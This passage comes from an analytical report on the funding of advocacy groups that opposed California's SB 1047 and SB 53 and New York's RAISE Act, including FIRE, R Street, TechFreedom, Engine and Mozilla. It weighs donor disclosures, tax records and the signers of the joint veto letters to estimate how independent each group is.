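FIRE may be absent from the SB 1047 lists because it had not yet hired Ari Cohn, its lead counsel for technology policy. He joined in the year to June 2025, after the committees had compiled those lists. Staffing can't explain FIRE's absence from the SB 53 list in September 2025, because by then it had the staff and had already published an argument it could have used. It may have thought SB 53 posed little threat to speech, or it may have preferred to work on chatbots and deepfakes. Neither explanation fits the theory that donors were paying FIRE to fight frontier AI bills.

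CalMatters' *Foundation For Individual Rights In Education (Fire)* lists the group's support for two California bills on campus free speech in 2017 and 2018. The entry uses FIRE's old name, so it may not include the group's later work in Sacramento. FIRE's federal lobbying is small for a group of its size. It reported $30,000 in expenses in an April 2025 filing (U.S. Senate, 2025).

### The tests applied to FIRE

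FIRE's early history suggests that it believes its arguments. It began in 1999 and spent more than two decades defending students and professors, often against officials who used broad anti-discrimination rules to punish speech. Its complaint about TRAIGA applies the same objection to software. Its leaders' politics also predate most of the known Koch money. Virginia Postrel, a former editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, was on the board by 2014. Co-founder Harvey Silverglate is an adjunct scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute and a former board president of the ACLU of Massachusetts. A libertarian funder would have found that FIRE already shared much of its outlook.

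Money may have made the most difference by funding FIRE's 2022 expansion. In March of that year, the board voted to broaden FIRE's mission beyond campuses and to change "in Education" in its name to "and Expression". Revenue more than doubled in the same fiscal year. Without the expansion, FIRE would probably have had no reason to comment on a Texas AI bill. The donors who paid for the expansion therefore helped create a new critic of AI laws, even if none of them ever discussed AI with FIRE.

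They probably did not have AI bills in mind, however. ChatGPT came out eight months after the board's vote, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. FIRE also spent much of the new money on publicity, according to its accounts. It spent $13.4 million on advertising in the year to June 2023, or 39% of its budget, and only $2.7 million the next year. Donors appear to have chosen FIRE for its work on free speech in general, which later led it to work on AI.

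FIRE could survive the loss of its Koch money. Its net assets in June 2025 would have covered about 26 months of spending. About a quarter of the gifts it received in the year to June 2024 came with donor restrictions, which can limit when FIRE spends the money or what it spends it on. Its accounts don't show whether any donor earmarked a gift for AI.

FIRE has often taken cases that many conservative donors would dislike. It represents the pollster Ann Selzer, whom President Trump sued over a poll that wrongly showed him losing Iowa. It filed briefs for Mahmoud Khalil and Rümeysa Öztürk, international students whom the government tried to deport over pro-Palestinian speech. According to FIRE's *Principled, Nonpartisan, Defending Your Rights*, it is also suing on behalf of Larry Bushart, a retired police officer who spent 37 days in jail for sharing a meme after the murder of conservative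 activist Charlie Kirk. Kirk's organization, Turning Point USA, received $1.4 million through DonorsTrust in 2022, far more than FIRE did.

These cases are good evidence that FIRE doesn't simply serve the Republican Party. They are weaker evidence that it is independent of Koch, whose network has also quarreled with Trump and backed one of his rivals in the 2024 primaries. An issue on which free speech and free markets conflict would be a better test, but FIRE mostly avoids economic policy.

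It is also hard to find FIRE opposing technology companies. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a group that enforces it mostly sues officials and public universities. When a state regulates a platform or a chatbot, FIRE and the company are usually on the same side. When FIRE launched its AI grants, it did warn that AI could become a "shadow censor" that suppresses dissent through hidden ranking rules. This criticized how companies might build their products, but FIRE offered grants for alternatives and did not call for a law, so the warning placed no burden on the industry.

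EFF, whose known donors are very different from FIRE's, made much the same argument about misuse. Since both groups also have long records in civil liberties, it is less likely that Koch money is needed to explain FIRE's argument.

### Critics of the donor base, and FIRE's reply

In Assigned Media, the journalist Billie Jean Sweeney makes a detailed case against FIRE, arguing that it built a profitable alliance with Koch and other right-wing donors, who wanted to use the First Amendment to promote their own views. As evidence, she cites FIRE's brief for Parents Defending Education, a conservative group that challenged an Ohio school district's policy on pronouns, and its legal director's argument against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. DonorsTrust gave Parents Defending Education $455,100 in 2022, so the two groups shared at least one funder.

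Sweeney's own reporting complicates the charge. The ACLU also filed a brief supporting the parents' group, on narrower grounds, and nobody accuses it of depending on Koch. She acknowledges that FIRE has moved away from the hard right as the Trump administration has attacked free speech, and she asks whether its older donors will tolerate the change. There is no sign yet in FIRE's total revenue that they are leaving. It rose by about $6.6 million in the year to June 2025, though gifts from new donors could have offset the loss of old ones.

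Sweeney also says FIRE made no comment when the University of Oklahoma suspended a teaching assistant who had failed a student's essay. Turning Point USA had led a media campaign against the instructor. It's fair to ask why FIRE stayed out, since academic freedom is one of its oldest causes. But FIRE received more than 1,200 requests for help from campuses in the year to June 2025 and can't have spoken publicly on all of them. Without knowing its reasons, an outsider can't tell whether it was being cautious about donors or was short of time.

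FIRE didn't answer Sweeney's questions about its contributors or how it chooses cases. It generally responds to charges of bias by calling itself "staunchly nonpartisan" and listing clients from both left and right. Its annual report cites both a Michigan school's ban on sweatshirts criticizing former President Biden and George Mason University's decision to call the police on a student who had criticized Trump. The list is good evidence against the claim that FIRE defends only conservatives, but it doesn't resolve questions about money, because a libertarian donor could be happy to fund both cases.

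## Free-market institutes, startup groups and Mozilla

The R Street Institute and TechFreedom, which favor free markets, and Engine, which speaks for startups, all asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Amazon and Google have paid all three, but the amounts aren't public, and R Street and TechFreedom also have other donors. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, criticized the same bill while getting most of its revenue from Google, which was buying search traffic rather than donating.

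### The joint letters

The first joint letter went to Wiener and the whole legislature. The copy that the International Center for Law & Economics posted has ten signers, including Adam Thierer of R Street, Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, and staff of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and ALEC Action. It is undated, but the first provision it criticizes is a procedure for certifying in advance that a model was safe, which legislators removed in June 2024.

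The signers' most original argument was about the $100 million cost threshold. Because computing gets cheaper, a company could spend enough on a model to be covered by the law, while a rival could train a similar one for less six months later and not be covered. This is a fair criticism of any threshold based on training costs, which SB 53 doesn't have. The signers also predicted that the bill would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier, and said that losing startups would hurt California because the state relies on capital gains taxes.

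Eight organizations signed the August 2024 veto letter: the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, R Street, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. According to the text on NetChoice's website, they accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They also said that the bill measured a model's cost by the "average market prices of cloud compute", which would be hard to calculate because large customers negotiate private discounts.

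Their weakest evidence was a study concluding that language models can't acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Research on 2024 models couldn't show how the more powerful models anticipated in the bill would behave.

Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA, sent their own *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), warning that the bill would weaken national security. In its *Request for Veto* (2024) a week later, the California Chamber of Commerce criticized the rules on identifying customers and shutting down models. The individuals who signed an *Open Letter* included Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress and a partner at a16z. Counting both O'Boyle's signature and his employer's would count one opponent twice.

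Five of the eight groups (Chamber of Progress, Engine, NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom) signed again in 2025 to oppose RAISE. SIIA, BSA and CCIA joined them, as did Chilson, with a note that he wasn't signing for the Abundance Institute. The signers objected to audits, fines and liability, and complained that New York would be regulating developers anywhere in the country. The text R Street published resembles the veto letter. In both, the signers contrast the bill's speculative benefits with harms that are "all too real", so someone probably reused the earlier draft.

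### What the companies disclose

Three companies with a stake in frontier AI publish lists of the groups they work with. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* names every US nonprofit that its public policy office paid $10,000 or more that year. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* names the groups that received the "most substantial contributions" from its US policy team. Meta gives only a "representative list" of groups it worked with in 2025 and says it sometimes supports their events, so a listing doesn't prove that Meta paid the group. None of the three gives amounts.

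Amazon says it may disagree with a group but expects its support to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests", which is close to a definition of donor selection. Google says in *Transparency* that it respects the groups' independence and doesn't endorse their entire agendas, which is also compatible with donor selection.

Many groups appear on the companies' lists. Amazon named 676 in 2024, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Payments for lobbying at AMAZON.COM*. Google's list includes the ACLU, the consumer group Public Knowledge and the libertarian Cato Institute. Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) counted 771 groups that Google, Facebook or Amazon had disclosed funding since 2015, but only 58 that all three had funded.

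The lists also contain errors and gaps. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) reports that Google removed 214 groups from its list and added 101 in early 2025, but it couldn't determine whether Google had stopped paying the removed groups. One of them, the National Network to End Domestic Violence, appears on Google's later list. The Future of Music Coalition, by contrast, said that Google kept listing it after its funding ended in 2016.

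EFF is on none of the three lists, which fits its policy of refusing money from these companies. FIRE is on Meta's list, which documents a link between FIRE and a developer of frontier models, but FIRE publishes no donor list that could show whether Meta gave it money. It would be worth asking FIRE and Meta, although FIRE never registered any opposition to SB 1047 or SB 53 that a 2025 payment could explain.

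### R Street

R Street publishes its accounts but not a full list of its donors. Staff of the Heartland Institute's Washington office founded it in 2012, breaking away after a conflict that also involved some of Heartland's donors. R Street Institute's *About R Street* links to its tax returns for every year since then and says it accepts no government funding. In a statement about its pandemic loan, R Street Institute (2020) said its money came from foundations, corporations and individuals.

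The R Street Institute's revenue in 2024 was $15.1 million, 99.2% of it from contributions, according to ProPublica. Foundations' tax returns identify some of the donors. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, which compiles those returns, lists $28.3 million from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025. The largest was the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which gave $7.1 million. The Knight Foundation gave $2.1 million, the US Energy Foundation $1.9 million and the Heising-Simons Foundation $1.35 million.

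InfluenceWatch calculates that left-leaning foundations, including Hewlett and the Energy Foundation, supplied 26% of R Street's contributions between 2012 and 2017, and 71% of its foundation money. Those figures imply that foundations of all kinds supplied about 37% of its contributions, and that the other 63% came from companies, individuals and other sources. The split may have changed by 2024, but money from unidentified sources could still make up the larger share.

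The known foundation grants don't explain R Street's position on SB 1047. The largest known grant from that year was $600,000 over three years for work on American self-government, according to the Packard Foundation's *R Street Institute*. Heising-Simons funded both R Street, which opposed the bill, and Encode, which co-sponsored it.

Amazon and Google had a clearer interest in the bill, and both named R Street in 2025. But one would expect a free-market institute to oppose SB 1047, whoever funds it. R Street is less protected than EFF or FIRE against the loss of a large donor, however, because its net assets would cover less than six months of spending.

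### TechFreedom and Engine

TechFreedom is much smaller, with gross receipts of $1.58 million in 2022, according to Give Freely, a site that republishes tax data. A company that gave $150,000 would supply 1% of R Street's income but nearly 10% of TechFreedom's. Amazon and Google both listed TechFreedom in 2025, and the missing amounts matter more for a group this small.

InfluenceWatch names two TechFreedom donors from 2019, the Charles Koch Institute and the National Association of Broadcasters, and also mentions Stand Together Trust, part of the Koch network. Broadcasters compete with Google and Meta for advertising, so TechFreedom's donors don't all want the same things. TechFreedom was skeptical of technology regulation before SB 1047. In January 2023 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to dismiss a petition that would in effect have required age checks for digital media and games.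 That request fits both TechFreedom's beliefs and the interests of internet companies, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

Engine has the closest documented ties to a single company, Google. The Intercept (2018) reported that Engine's three founders had all worked at Google, that Google had funded Engine for five years, and that Engine and Google had used the same lobbying firm. Google had also paid for a research paper that Engine released. The story drew on a report by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog, which said a Google policy manager had helped create Engine. When Engine launched in 2011, it told reporters it would counter the lobbying of companies such as Google.

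Oracle, which was in a lawsuit with Google, helped pay for the watchdog's Google Transparency Project, and the watchdog wouldn't name the other donors, according to Fortune (2016). An Oracle executive replied that the project's work consisted of accurate public records. That is a reasonable defense of the research, because readers can check the records, but Engine could defend its analysis of a bill the same way.

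The Intercept reported that Engine's positions on patents, piracy, skilled immigration and Section 230 matched Google's. In 2017, leaders of Engine and the Charles Koch Institute wrote a joint article defending legal immunity for internet platforms, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network*. Startups that host users' posts need that immunity too, so the shared positions don't prove that Engine was working for Google. Engine says it gives startups a seat at the table.

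Engine also wrote to Wiener on its own on 6 August 2024. It acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill and noted his point that it would apply to only a very small number of developers, but argued that startups would suffer indirectly. If liability discouraged companies from releasing open models, Engine said, startups would lose free software that saves them the most expensive part of development, and would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

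That argument reflects a real interest of startups that Google doesn't fully share, since Google sells access to its best models. This is some evidence that Engine wasn't simply repeating Google's case. It is weaker evidence that Engine is independent of technology companies in general, because Engine is also on Meta's list, and Meta was releasing open models at the time.

Little is on the public record about the Abundance Institute. Two of its staff signed the first letter against SB 1047, and all three companies named it on their lists in 2025, but the amounts are unknown. The Foundation for American Innovation is on the same three lists but signed none of the joint letters.

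### Counting the money behind the veto letter

The signers of the veto letter told Newsom that they came from "across the ideological spectrum". They did, since Chamber of Progress calls itself center-left and R Street supports free markets. Readers reasonably give extra weight to agreement between groups that usually disagree, because such groups are less likely to share a bias. But if most of the groups take money from the same companies, they may share one despite their different politics. Signing is also easy, since one group can write the letter and the others need only approve it.

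The industry connection wasn't secret. Chamber of Progress called it a "tech industry letter" in its press release, and Pluribus News' *Tech coalition presses Newsom to reject AI regulation bill* described the signers as tech and business groups. But the letter itself didn't name any funders. To estimate how many separate sources of money are behind a letter like this, a reader can take four steps:

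1. List the organizations, leaving out people who signed only for themselves.
2. Record each one's known funders and the year, and write "unknown" where the records run out.
3. Treat signers as one source if they share any funder. This gives the lowest count.
4. Count again, combining signers only if the same group of funders supplies most of their income. This gives the highest count.

| Signer | Amazon, 2025 | Google, 2025 | Meta, 2025 | Other known funders | Technology companies' share of income |
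|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area Council | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chamber of Progress | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Other corporate partners | Nearly all |
| Context Fund | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Engine | Listed | Listed | Listed | Unknown | Unknown |
| NetChoice | Listed | Listed | Listed | Other member companies | Probably most |
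| R Street | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Hewlett, Knight, Packard and other foundations | Unknown |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Listed | Listed | Listed | Unknown | Unknown |
| TechFreedom | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Koch network, National Association of Broadcasters | Unknown |

Amazon alone connects seven of the letter's eight signers, and the eighth, Context Fund, may or may not share a funder with them. The lowest count of separate funding sources is therefore one or two. The highest is seven, which groups only Chamber of Progress and NetChoice because they are the only two that clearly belong together.

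A better estimate is four separate sources: the company money behind the four business associations and probably Engine, R Street's mix of donors, TechFreedom's donors, and whoever funds Context Fund. The lowest count is too low because a $10,000 payment from Amazon doesn't justify counting R Street and Chamber of Progress as one source, and the highest treats every unknown as a separate source. The estimate would fall if Amazon and Google turned out to supply a large part of R Street's or TechFreedom's budget.

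The years don't match either, because the lists cover 2025 and the signers wrote in August 2024. Readers can check Amazon's archive of earlier statements to see whether it was already paying the same seven groups. The RAISE letter is from 2025, the same year as the lists. Seven of its eight organizations, all but BSA, are on both Amazon's and Google's lists. That count leaves out Chilson, who signed for himself.

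Some money reaches groups through trade associations. NetChoice gave $580,000 in 2024 to Patriot Voices, more than 75% of what that group raised, according to Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*. Patriot Voices, which former Senator Rick Santorum helped found, was fighting the Kids Online Safety Act. A search for grants from Google or Meta would have missed this payment, so a full count should include trade association grants to the other signers.

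Issue One and its allies have asked nonprofits to pledge to disclose any funding from large technology companies. The request came out of the debate over child safety. The Next Web's *Meta and Google fund the kids groups they cite back at regulators* reports that the two companies have long funded parents' and child-safety groups that then endorse them to regulators. If each signer of a joint letter listed its largest company funders and the share of its budget they provide, legislators wouldn't need to estimate how much the group relies on them.

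### Mozilla and its contract with Google

Mozilla doesn't fit this method well because its money from Google isn't a gift, and Google's list of policy contributions doesn't include it. But Google's search payments supplied $510 million of Mozilla's $593 million in revenue in 2022, or 86%, according to Fortune (2024). The 2022 accounts were the latest available when Mozilla wrote about SB 1047. No donor to EFF or FIRE is known to supply close to that share.

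In return, Firefox sends its users' searches to Google by default. The Mozilla Corporation, which runs the browser business, passes part of its income to the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. According to Mozilla, the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities in 2023, compared with $7.8 million in donations and grants. The Corporation's royalties from search partners fell that year. The letter on SB 1047 came just from "Mozilla", so the distinction between the two bodies doesn't separate Mozilla's policy work from Google's money.

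In that letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face told Wiener they strongly supported effective AI regulation. They praised CalCompute and asked him to define "reasonable assurance" more clearly, broaden the definition of open-source AI, and require regulators to update the computing threshold as models proved safe. They compared the bill to asking a word processor's maker to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. Their tone was friendly, but they wanted changes to the bill's "fundamental structure".

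Mozilla hardened its position after the August amendments. As the bill went to the governor, Mozilla thanked Wiener for many positive changes but asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source and "pursue alternatives". That comes close to requesting a veto. Google also wanted a veto, but Mozilla's stated reason was that the bill would help a few large technology companies dominate AI, and Google is one of the most obvious examples.

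A commercial contract differs from a donation because the payer gets something valuable in return. A donor can save money by no longer giving to a critic. If Google dropped Firefox, it would lose searches that it evidently considers worth more than $510 million a year, and a rival search engine could buy them. Google would be unlikely to give up those searches to punish Mozilla over a letter about one state bill. Google also has an ordinary business reason to pay Mozilla, so the contract isn't evidence that it chose Mozilla for its views on AI.

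The contract still gives Google leverage. Mozilla might have trouble finding another buyer at the same price, and Google could offer worse terms at the next renewal without ending the deal. The contract should therefore count fully toward Mozilla's dependence on Google, but it is much weaker evidence than a donation would be that Google shaped or selected Mozilla's position.

Mozilla's views on SB 1047 also have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve Google. Mozilla has built open-source software for over 25 years, and its specific requests would have helped open-source developers more than Google. The Google contract is a much better reason to be skeptical of Mozilla's views on search competition. Three days before the letter to Wiener, a federal judge ruled against Google in an antitrust case that put hundreds of millions of dollars in payments to Mozilla at risk.
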